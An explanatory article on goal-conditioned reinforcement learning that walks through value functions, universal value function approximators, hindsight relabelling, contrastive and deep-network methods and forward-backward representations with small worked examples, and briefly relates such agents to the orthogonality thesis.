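# Goal-conditioned and instruction-following agents: how far one capability serves many goals

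## What is a goal-conditioned agent?

A goal-conditioned agent is a system that receives its goal as an input each time it runs, along with observations of its surroundings. The same trained robot can be given a target pose on one run and a command to walk backwards on the next, without any change to its trained network. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Usually, engineers fix the score before training starts and the system learns to do one thing well. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, traces the attempt to serve many goals with one agent back to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993.

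### States, actions and rewards

An agent acts in an environment. At each moment the environment is in some state, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. One run from a starting state to an end point is called an episode.

For a physical machine, states and actions are long lists of numbers. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a humanoid robot whose full state is 463 numbers describing the body's height, pose, rotation and velocities. An action is 29 numbers, one target for each joint, and the controller issues a new set 50 times a second. The real robot never has access to its full state, because its sensors supply only 64 numbers at each step. Outside of board games, agents usually can't observe the full state, and they commonly compensate by keeping a record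 of recent observations.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's internal numbers.

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or step a number, and training adjusts the agent to make the total large. The number can stand for anything, such as points in a game, metres walked, or 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

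Most work in the field does not add up rewards at face value but discounts the later ones, multiplying by a factor γ (gamma, between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discounted agent prefers the quicker of two routes to the same place because later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also treat 1 − γ as the chance that the whole interaction stops at the next step, so γ = 0.95 suits an agent whose interaction is expected to last about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

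The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards under the agent's policy. A state's value can easily differ from its immediate reward. For example, a square next to the exit of a maze gives no reward, but it has a high value because the exit is one step away.

### The goal as an input

In this scheme, the goal is specified by the reward function, which is used during training. The finished policy π(a | s) does not take the goal as an input, so anyone who wants a different result must write a new reward function and train again. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), another survey, distinguishes this standard policy, which depends only on the state, from a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which depends on both the state and the goal.

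As a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into an end wall. The episode ends with a reward of 1 when the agent is in the goal cell, and nothing else earns a reward.

If the goal is always cell 5, training will produce the policy "always go right", which is optimal because it takes the shortest path from every cell. If the reward then moves to cell 1, an agent following this policy from any of the other four cells walks to the wrong end and stays there. If the reward moves to cell 3, the agent reaches it from cells 1 and 2 but never from cells 4 and 5. Cell 5 is the only goal that "always go right" reaches from every cell.

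The rule "step towards g" works for all 25 state-goal pairs formed by the five positions and five goals, including the five in which the agent is already at its goal. "Always go right" succeeds in only ten of the twenty pairs that require movement. But if a test always started the agent in cell 1, an agent that only went right would reach every goal and appear to have mastered all five.

Value functions extend in the same way. With γ = 0.9, the value of each position under the best policy depends on the goal as follows:

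| Agent in | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Cell 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Cell 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Cell 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cell 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A table of values for a goal-conditioned agent has a row for each state and a column for each goal. An agent with one fixed goal needs only one column. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposes estimating the whole table with a single learned function, V(s, g), of the state s and the goal g.

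One short rule is enough for so many pairs because a step to the right raises the cell number by one whatever the goal is, and only whether raising it helps depends on g. *EVOKE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, is based on the same separation between what an action does and how useful that is. A transition T gives the action's consequence, and a score u_g rates how useful that consequence is for goal g. T is the same for all goals, so an agent that has learned it can use it for any of them.

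However, training does not guarantee that an agent will learn T. If an agent meets each situation under only one goal, it can score perfectly by learning a habitual action for each familiar situation. *EVOKE* therefore presents the same situation under different goals. In cell 3 of the corridor, goal 1 and goal 5 require opposite steps, so no rule based on the cell alone can be right for both.

The notation π(a | s, g) doesn't specify how a policy uses the goal, or whether it uses it at all. As Colas and colleagues observe, it can describe five separate policies and a switch that selects the right one. It can also describe a policy that takes in g but always goes right. Even a correct goal-conditioned policy may be a list of 25 memorised answers, which would produce the same steps as the short rule in the five-cell corridor. In a thousand-cell corridor, the list would need a million entries,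 while the rule would work unchanged.

### A new goal or a new task

"Goal" and "task" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, and many robotics papers use "task" for both. Colas and colleagues distinguish them more strictly, and their usage is worth keeping. In their usage, a task is a complete decision problem, consisting of the possible states and actions, the starting conditions, the dynamics (how the world responds to each action) and the reward function. Two tasks may differ in any of these. A change of goal is the special case in which only the reward function differs. *Reinforcement Learning* separates multi-goal from multi-task learning on the same basis.

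Moving the target from cell 5 to cell 2 changes the goal. Swapping the commands, so that "left" moves the agent right and "right" moves it left, changes the task. The policy "step towards g", which was perfect before the swap, now fails in all twenty pairs that require movement, so an agent can be equally good at every goal in one world and still be useless in a slightly different one.

In a physical example, Li and colleagues fixed an extra 4 kg to the humanoid robot's torso and asked it to balance on one leg. The goal was an ordinary target pose, but the load changed how the body responded, and the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. Searching for a better internal code for the goal, without changing the network, kept it balanced for more than 15 seconds. The first attempt shows how well the controller copes with a changed body, but not whether it is better at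 some goals than at others. Testing that requires keeping the world fixed while varying the goal.

The distinction between a new goal and a new environment is less clear in practice than in theory. Different goals lead an agent to different parts of the same world, and it may have little experience of some of them. If an agent has spent its training in the first ten cells of a long corridor and is then given cell 900 as a goal, it has, in effect, a new place to learn about, even though only the goal has changed by the strict definition.

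### The forms a goal can take

A goal must give the policy an input and provide a way to determine whether the agent has succeeded. Colas and colleagues include both in their definition of a goal, which combines a compact code for the policy with a function that measures achievement. Three forms of goal are common, and they differ in how hard the code and the function are to supply.

The simplest kind of goal is a target state, as in the corridor. The reward is 1 if the current state matches the target and 0 otherwise. Exact matches almost never occur when the state consists of joint angles or positions in a room, so designers reward any state within a set distance of the target, or give more reward the closer the agent gets. The target may specify only part of the state, such as a position in a maze or the places where some blocks should end up, and it can also be a photograph. Much of the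 literature uses "goal" to mean only a target state. For example, *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines the field as learning a single policy for reaching diverse target states.

A goal can also be a reward function, which the user gives to an agent that has already finished training. This is more general than a target state, because any target state can be rewritten as a reward function, but many reward functions have no single target state. For example, suppose the corridor has a reward of 1 in cell 1 and a reward of 2 in cell 5, and the episode ends at either. The rule "step towards g" no longer works, because there is no single g. From cell 2, with γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46, so the agent should go right. With γ = 0.5, the values are 0.5 and 0.25, so it should go left. The agent has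 to compare discounted rewards, which it didn't need to do in the simple corridor. On the humanoid, Li and colleagues used rewards for the speed of the body, the height of the wrists and the height of the pelvis. When they added a reward for moving backwards to one for raising the arms, the robot did both at once.

The third form is a sentence. Language can specify a whole class of outcomes ("grow any blue object") or an order of events, such as opening one door only after another, which can't be seen in a snapshot of the final state. Sentences are also the easiest form for people to supply. But they make it harder to judge whether the goal has been met, and the agent has to connect the words to the things around it. One way to turn a sentence into a reward function is to convert the sentence and an image of the current state into lists of numbers and use their similarity as the reward.

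*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* shows that written goal descriptions may help an agent little at first. This 2026 study trains one policy to pursue many written goals in Craftax, a survival game for testing agents. A language encoder with frozen weights turns each description into input for the policy. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the moment the chosen goal is achieved and 0 at all other times, with no credit for getting close or for achieving something else along the way. The encoder may represent similar descriptions similarly, but the policy still has to learn by playing how each description relates to the game.

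Robots that take instructions have the same structure. In *CoachSI* (2026), a method for such robots to improve themselves, the policy takes an observation and an instruction and returns a short sequence of movements. The instruction may name a single skill, such as opening a cabinet, or a goal that requires several skills in a row. When the agent is a language model, the goal is part of the text it reads. In *EVOKE*, that text also includes the history so far and the actions currently available.

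One system can accept goals in more than one form. The humanoid controller converts poses, reward functions and recorded motions into the same kind of internal code. The set of goals that a system can accept is its goal space, which can include goals it fails to achieve. Li and colleagues gave the robot at least one pose that its body could not adopt. The robot accepted the goal and settled into a natural posture close to it.

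### Why these systems bear on the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else.

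People usually argue about this claim using imaginary agents, such as a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips. Goal-conditioned agents seem to offer a way to test it, because the experimenter can change g and measure the result while the trained network, and whatever skill it contains, stays the same. In the five-cell corridor, the result fits the thesis because "step towards g" works equally well for cell 1 and cell 5. A large network trained on uneven experience may not be equally competent for every goal.

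Goal-conditioned agents are an imperfect test of the orthogonality thesis. A goal given as input for one episode may not be a final goal in Bostrom's sense. And as Yudkowsky stresses in *Orthogonality Thesis*, the thesis is about which agents are possible, not about every architecture, so a robot that fails at half its goals would not refute it. But goal-conditioned agents, unlike the paperclip machine, exist and can be measured. Experiments on them can address how much of an agent's skill carries over when only the goal changes, and for which goals it fails to carry over.

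## How does one network learn to reach many goals?

An agent pursues one goal at a time, but each step it takes provides information about how to reach many others. A robot that sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall has still recorded a route to the hall. The main ways of training goal-conditioned agents differ in how they use this information.

### A table of distances

Early work on the problem started from Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the latest action towards that step's reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Like a policy trained on a fixed reward, these estimates serve only one goal.

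Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, proposed an alternative for goals that change over time. It estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. The distance is 0 when s is the goal. Otherwise, after a step from s to a new state s′, the algorithm makes this update:

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α (1 + min DG(s′, a′, g))

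The minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. To reach g, the agent picks the action with the smallest DG.

The update depends on what an action did, whatever the agent's reason for taking it, so Kaelbling applied it to every possible goal after every step. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor is heading for cell 5 and steps from cell 3 to cell 4. If its estimates for cell 4 are already correct and α is 1, it learns from this one step that going right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 in one step, cell 5 in two, cell 2 in three and cell 1 in four. The agent wasn't trying to reach cells 1 or 2, but those distances are useful because it can compare them with the shorter distances for going left. Learning about one way of behaving from experience of another is called off-policy learning, and nearly every method below depends on it.

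Kaelbling reports in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, that updating all goals at once needed an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning when the goals kept changing. But the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, or two million entries for a thousand-cell corridor, and the work per step grows with the number of states. To reduce both, Kaelbling grouped the states around landmarks. In a small grid world, this version ran more than three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but its final performance was somewhat worse, partly because its routes had to follow the landmarks.

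### One learner for each goal

A table doesn't work for a robot whose sensor readings almost never repeat exactly. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) replaced the table with small learners called demons. Each demon has its own reward function, stopping condition and approximate value function. All the demons learn in parallel from whatever the robot is doing.

In one experiment, a wheeled robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each. Eight demons learned from this experience, each learning to maximise a different sensor reading, such as the speed of a wheel or the signal from a proximity sensor. When each demon controlled the robot in turn, all eight performed close to optimally. A demon trained alone needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in sequence would have taken about 200,000. Adding more demons would have required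 more computation but no more driving time, because they would have learned from the same steps.

The demons shared their experience and a fixed coding of the sensor readings, but no learned weights. If one demon had learned to turn the robot towards a wall, another with a slightly different target would have had to learn from scratch. A system like this can only serve goals that already have a demon.

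### One value function for all goals

Schaul and colleagues replaced the collection of demons with a single function, V(s, g), called a universal value function approximator (UVFA). They reasoned that goals resemble each other just as states do. The best route to one target cell is usually almost the best route to the cell beside it, and a network can use that similarity.

Building a UVFA starts with giving every goal a pseudo-reward, which is used to learn about that goal whether or not the environment rewards it. When the goal is a state, the pseudo-reward is 1 for entering that state and 0 otherwise. The usual discount factor γ is replaced by a pseudo-discount, which equals γ everywhere except at the goal, where it drops to 0 so that nothing after arrival counts. With these two definitions, reaching each goal becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with its own best policy and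 value function.

The next step is to arrange the values in a state-by-goal table like the one for the corridor. The values can come from exact calculation in a small world or from Horde demons in a larger one. Some entries may be missing.

They then factorise the table. Each state gets a short list of n numbers, φ(s), and each goal gets a list of the same length, ψ(g). The aim is to choose the lists so that multiplying them number by number and adding up the results comes close to the entry in the table:

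V(s, g) ≈ φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

The lists are called embeddings, and n is the rank of the factorisation. A low-rank factorisation uses far fewer numbers per state than the table has columns, so it has to capture what the columns have in common.

For the five-cell corridor, two numbers per cell are enough. The corridor's table is symmetric, so a cell can use the same pair as a state and as a goal:

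| Cell | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 0.89 | −0.40 |

The first number is highest in the middle of the corridor, and the second gives the cell's position from left to right. For an agent in cell 2 with goal 5, the estimated value is 0.94 × 0.89 + 0.26 × (−0.40) = 0.73, which matches the true value. The largest error occurs when the agent is already at its goal in cell 3, where the estimate is 0.92 instead of 1.00. Even so, an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the higher estimate takes the right step in all twenty state-goal pairs that require movement.

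Schaul and colleagues saw the same pattern in a grid of four connected rooms. Policies became optimal at a low rank, while the values kept getting more accurate as the rank rose. With three numbers per state, one appeared to separate the middle of the grid from its corners, and the other two together identified the room. Factorisation also fills in missing values. If the corridor table had no entry for cell 2 and goal 5, the other entries in row 2 and column 5 would still determine the two embeddings, and their product would give the missing value.

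Factorisation only provides embeddings for the states and goals in the table, so the last step is a regression in which two neural networks learn to produce the embeddings from descriptions. One network learns to map a description of a state, such as an image of a room, to φ(s), and the other learns to map a description of a goal to ψ(g). The second network can then compute an embedding for a goal that has no column in the table, and the product of this embedding with φ(s) gives a value for every state. In a small test world, this two-stage procedure learned about ten times faster than training the networks directly on the values.

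Schaul and colleagues also trained a UVFA without any table, using a variant of Q-learning. The algorithm picks a random step from the agent's experience and a random goal, and makes this update:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α (r_g + γ_g max Q(s′, a′, g))

Here r_g is the pseudo-reward, γ_g is the pseudo-discount, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This is close to Kaelbling's update, with discounted rewards in place of step counts and a network in place of the table. The update is prone to instability because the network learns from targets it computes itself while also generalising across goals. To steady it, the researchers replaced the product of the two embeddings with γ raised to the power of the distance between them. In the corridor, this form is exact and needs only one number per cell, the cell's position. For example, the value of cell 2 for goal 5 is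 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. How a network combines state and goal can therefore make the structure of a world easier or harder to learn.

### Goals between and beyond the training goals

Schaul and colleagues tested whether their networks could handle goals they had never trained on. They scored policies on a scale where 0 matches random movement and 1 matches optimal behaviour.

One test used a single room of seven by seven squares, some filled with deadly lava. The researchers picked half of the possible positions at random as training goals and tested the network on the other half. The network's values and policies for these unseen goals were good enough to be useful. Because the training goals were scattered over the whole room, an unseen goal usually had training goals nearby, so the network only had to interpolate.

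Another test, in the four-room grid, required extrapolation. The training goals were all in three of the rooms, and the test goals were all in the fourth. Policy quality for the test goals was 24% ± 8%, meaning that the agent gained only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random movement. This was despite the walls, the moves and the agent being the same for every goal. The network also had some help, because it had seen the fourth room's squares as states and shared its early layers between states and goals. On this evidence, how well a UVFA handles a new goal depends heavily on where that goal lies relative to its training goals.

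Even if a network does poorly on new goals at first, it can learn them with little extra training. In a three-room lava world, a network already trained on one set of goals learned a new set well from about 1,000 samples, while an untrained network needed about 100,000.

The same team applied the method to the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man*, treating each pellet on the screen as a goal described by its two coordinates. They trained 150 demons from the screen image and used 29 of them to train a UVFA. For five pellets outside those 29, the UVFA's predicted value maps looked similar to those the pellets' own demons had learned. This is weaker evidence than the maze results, because the comparison was visual and the researchers gave no score for the resulting play, describing it only as "decent".

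Direct Q-learning generalised well in a two-room world once the training data covered about a quarter of all state-goal pairs, although its policies never became fully optimal. The missing pairs were random, so the experiment again tested interpolation more than extrapolation.

### Turning failures into successes

Direct Q-learning has a practical problem when the only reward is for success. If the agent never reaches its goal, every step earns the same reward and there is nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, dealt with this by pretending afterwards that the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. The general technique is called hindsight relabelling, and their algorithm repeats four steps:

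1. Choose a goal g and a starting state, and run an episode with the current policy plus some random variation.
2. Store every step of the episode together with g and the reward that the step earned for g.
3. Choose one or more goals that the episode did achieve, such as its final state. Store every step again with each of these goals in place of g, recalculating the reward.
4. Train the network on a random sample of stored steps, using an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning.

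Relabelling is valid for the same reason as Kaelbling's all-goals updates. It also requires a way to find, for any given state, a goal that the state satisfies, and a reward function that can score any step for any goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, and action i flips bit i. The starting and target rows are random. An episode lasts n steps, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the target.

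In a four-bit example, the agent starts at 0000 with the target 1111. It flips the second bit, the fourth, the second again and then the first, which takes it through 0100, 0101 and 0001 to 1001. Every step earns −1, so the episode doesn't show the agent that any flip was better than another. If the episode is relabelled with 1001 as the target, the last step succeeds, and the agent has an example of why it should flip the first bit when only that bit differs from the target. Later updates pass credit back to the flip of the fourth bit, which was also necessary.

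Longer rows make accidental success very rare. With 13 bits, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible rows, and an agent flipping bits at random would hit the target at most once in about 585 episodes. With 40 bits, it would succeed at most once in about 27 billion. In the experiment, a standard deep Q-learning agent solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, while the same agent with hindsight relabelling solved it easily up to 50 bits. A network with a single hidden layer of 256 units can't have stored a separate answer for each of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit targets, so it must have learned something close to the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the target. However, the training and test targets came from the same uniform distribution, so the puzzle doesn't test the kind of extrapolation that the fourth room required.

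The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm failed at all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. Relabelling worked best when each step had four or eight extra goals, taken from states later in the same episode. More than eight made performance worse, because too few of the stored steps then kept their original goal. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After the researchers retrained it with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

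An agent that practised with varied targets also learned individual goals faster than one that always had the same target, so the paper recommends training on several goals even when only one matters. In these tasks, at least, practice at one target helped with the others, and the goals did not compete for the network's capacity.

Relabelling can only turn outcomes that occurred into successes. If a robot never lifts the box, no episode contains a lifted box to use as a goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore had to start half of the lifting episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table, where the arm could succeed by pushing.

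### Learning which states follow from which

Hindsight relabelling still uses a reward function and Q-learning. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can do without both. They train a network to recognise which future states belong with which actions, using examples that pair a state and action with another state. The other state comes from later in the same run in positive examples, and from the future of a randomly chosen state and action in negative ones.

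The network has two parts, which turn the state and action into an embedding φ(s, a) and the candidate future state into an embedding ψ(g). Their product is a score, f(s, a, g), and training raises the score for positive examples and lowers it for negative ones. With a perfectly trained network, the score would be

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent in g at some later time after it takes action a in state s, with near times weighted more than distant ones. The other term, p(g), is how common g is overall.

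For example, suppose a doorway makes up 10% of all future states in the data, 30% of those that follow a step to the right and 5% of those that follow a step to the left. The score for going right is log 3 = 1.10, and the score for going left is log 0.5 = −0.69. An agent whose goal is the doorway should go right. The overall frequency of 10% shifts both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

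Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this score is equivalent to a goal-conditioned value function when the reward is the probability of being at the goal on the next step. A positive example is also a relabelled goal, because it treats a state the agent reached later as if it had been the target. They therefore regard hindsight relabelling as a complete learning algorithm, whereas earlier work had treated it as an addition to one. Successor features and forward-backward representations also use a product of two embeddings, and extend it from target states to arbitrary rewards.

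The probabilities in the proof, however, describe what the agent did on average while pursuing many different goals, and an agent trying to reach the doorway might behave differently. The guarantee that each round of training improves the policy, up to a small error, holds only with a finite set of states and actions, a perfectly trained network and a filter that discards some of the data. The main experiments ran without the filter because it sometimes reduced performance.

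In those experiments, the contrastive method was the only one to solve the hardest manipulation task, moving an object from one bin to another, when the agents had direct access to object positions. When the agents had only camera images, it succeeded less than half the time on that task and on a pushing task, but the competing methods made no progress on either. However, a method that directly modelled the distribution of future states did better than the contrastive method in a maze where a four-legged robot had only to reach a pair of coordinates.

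### What depth has added

Until recently, most reinforcement-learning networks had two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. The agents received no demonstrations or rewards, and the researchers scored them by how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode they spent near their goal. Networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times higher than four-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, more than 20 times higher in some long mazes and more than 50 times higher in tasks with a simulated humanoid.

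The gains often came suddenly at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall, a humanoid with a 64-layer network collapsed, while one with a 256-layer network vaulted over the wall. Depth also changed the values the networks learned. In another maze, a four-layer network rated positions roughly by straight-line distance from the goal, even when a wall stood in between. A 64-layer network gave high values to positions along the route the robot would have to take.

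Wang and colleagues then tested whether depth helps with unfamiliar combinations of start and goal. They trained a four-legged robot only on start and goal pairs at most 3 units apart, then tested it on longer journeys around a wall, in a maze that spanned 6 units. The robot had to combine short journeys into a longer one, whereas the four-room experiment tested it on goals in a room that contained no training goals. Four-layer networks reached only the easiest test goal, which was 4 units away. Networks with 16 layers had moderate success, but even networks with 64 layers reached the hardest goal only some of the time.

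Extra depth can't make up for missing experience. In another experiment, one network explored while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from the data it gathered. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did poorly when the explorer was shallow and covered less ground. Depth also brought little benefit on OGBench, a benchmark where agents learn from a fixed dataset, and none to the methods that combined hindsight relabelling with Q-learning-style updates.

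Another recent improvement came from changing how the policy receives its goal. A contrastive agent's value network can learn the route around a wall, but its policy network normally gets the goal as plain coordinates, which point straight through the wall. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave the policy the goal's direction and distance in the value network's embedding space. During training, they also sent the agent towards intermediate targets that it had visited before. Final success rates rose on seven of nine tasks, including from 4.4% to 55.4% on a task in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder. An ordinary policy with the same number of parameters reached 4.7% on that task, so network size doesn't explain the gain.

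Results still varied widely between tasks. The new method raised success from 0% to 8.4% for a humanoid in a maze but lowered it from 22.6% to 12.9% for a four-legged robot that had to move a ball. The researchers traced most of that loss to the intermediate targets, since a version that always headed for the final goal scored 21.4%.

### All goals at once, again

Contrastive methods assume that each state achieves one goal, as when the goal is a position. That assumption doesn't hold in the survival game Craftax, where a player can achieve two goals at once by holding five pieces of wood while standing next to a furnace. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) returned to Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal after every step and applied it to 512 goals in Craftax.

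The LEO network takes only the state as input, not the goal, and outputs a value for every action under every goal, so one pass through the network can update its values for all 512 goals. To act, the agent looks up the values for the goal it has been given. Training LEO was only 34% slower than training on a single goal per step, while relabelling every step 512 times would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

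LEO made progress on many hard goals that other methods rarely reached, but it often did worse on easy ones. The researchers attribute this to how the networks use their computation: a UVFA can use all of it for the current goal, while LEO has to compute outputs for all 512 goals and then use only one. This is a drawback of serving many goals with one network. In the robot-arm experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, by contrast, extra goals only helped. The arm's goals were all positions for the same object and required similar movements, whereas goals in Craftax can require opposite behaviour.

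Matthews and colleagues got better results by training LEO alongside a network that, unlike LEO, takes the goal as an input. For example, the goal-input network never learned to collect coal when trained alone. LEO learned early to collect it some of the time, and when the two were trained together, the goal-input network learned from those successes and became much better at the task than LEO. The combined systems did well on hard goals without losing performance on easy ones.

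LEO needs a fixed, finite list of goals and learns a separate set of outputs for each. Adding a goal requires changing the network and training it further, whereas a network that takes the goal as an input can at least attempt a new one.

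## Can one trained agent maximise any reward function it is given?

A fixed list of goals like LEO's can't cover every possible reward function. Even if each cell of a thousand-cell corridor could only give a reward of 0 or 1, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reward functions, and a user might think of a new one after training. To pursue it zero-shot, with no further training, the agent must already have learned something useful whatever the reward is.

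### Separating the world from the goal

Where an action leads does not depend on the goal, so an agent can learn that part of the action's value in advance. The successor measure, M, records it as the discounted amount of time a policy will spend in each future state. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, start counting from the state that follows the action:

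M(s, a, s′) = P(s₁ = s′) + γP(s₂ = s′) + γ²P(s₃ = s′) + …

Here s₁ is the state immediately after action a, s₂ is the one after that, and the policy chooses every action after the first. To get the value of the action, multiply each state's weight by its reward and add up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

In a chain of three states, A, B and C, with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay where it is or go right, but it can never leave C. If it starts in A and always goes right, it is in B after one step and in C after every later step, so B gets a weight of 1 and C gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. If it always stays in A, A gets a weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

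Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and C gives a reward of 3. Going right is worth 3 and staying is worth 2, so the agent should go right. If the reward in C drops to 1, going right is worth 1, so the agent should stay. The agent can work this out from the same weights, without taking another step in the chain.

### From judging policies to finding the best one

A successor measure gives one policy's value under any reward function, but it doesn't show whether a better policy exists. If the only reward is 1 for each step spent in B, then always going right is worth 1 and always staying in A is worth 0. The best policy, going to B and staying there, is worth 2, but comparing the first two policies would never reveal it. The agent could compute a successor measure for every policy, but a thousand-cell corridor with two actions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, even without counting those that choose actions at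 random.

One way to search more efficiently starts with successor features, which Li and colleagues trace to work by André Barreto and others in 2017. The designer describes each state by a short list of features, φ(s), such as a robot's speed and the height of its head, and assumes that any reward of interest is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·w, where w is the list of weights. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect under a given policy. The value of an action is then ψ(s, a)·w, so a new reward requires only a new w.

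A rule called generalised policy improvement uses these values to combine several known policies. In each state, it computes the value of taking each action once and then following each of the known policies, and it picks the action with the highest value. In the chain, suppose the agent knows the policies "always stay" and "always go right", and only B gives a reward:

| First action | Value if the agent then always stays | Value if the agent then always goes right |
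|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 0 | 0.5 |
| In A, go right | 2 | 1 |
| In B, stay | 2 | 1 |
| In B, go right | 0 | 0 |

Going right has the highest value in A, and staying has the highest value in B. The rule therefore produces the best policy, which is to go to B and stay there, even though neither known policy does this. If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good in every state as the best of the known policies.

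But under this rule, the agent looks only one action ahead before falling back on a known policy. If "always stay" were the only known policy and only C gave a reward, both actions in A would be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to leave A. The method also can't represent a reward that depends on something missing from the features.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning both the features and the policies. Their agent has a continuous family of policies, one for each code z, where z is a list of d numbers. The forward network F(s, a, z) describes where the policy for z will go after action a in state s. The backward network B(s′) describes s′ as a place to arrive at. Training adjusts them so that their product approximates the successor measure, much as UVFAs approximate a table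 of values with two embeddings:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. No reward appears in the training. The algorithm picks a step from the agent's experience and a random z, and adjusts the networks so that their prediction from one state agrees with their prediction from the next.

When the user supplies a reward function, the agent converts it into a code:

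z = E[B(s) r(s)]

This is an average over states from the training data, with each state's backward embedding multiplied by its reward. Substituting the approximation for M into the earlier formula for value gives

Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·z

The policy for z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. This product is also the policy's value under the new reward, so changing its action in any state would not improve the policy, which makes it optimal. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the networks satisfy these equations exactly for every z, the agent can compute the optimal policy for any reward function this way.

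In the chain, a code of three numbers is enough for an exact solution, because z can be the list of rewards in A, B and C. If only B gives a reward, z is (0, 1, 0), and its policy goes to B and stops. The forward network's output for going right from A is (0, 2, 0), so the value is 2. For staying in A one step longer, the output is (1, 1, 0), so the value is 1.

The code z can also represent other kinds of goal. To reach a target state g, the agent sets z to that state's backward embedding, B(g). To imitate a recorded motion, it sets z to the average of the backward embeddings of the states in the recording.

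### What a short code leaves out

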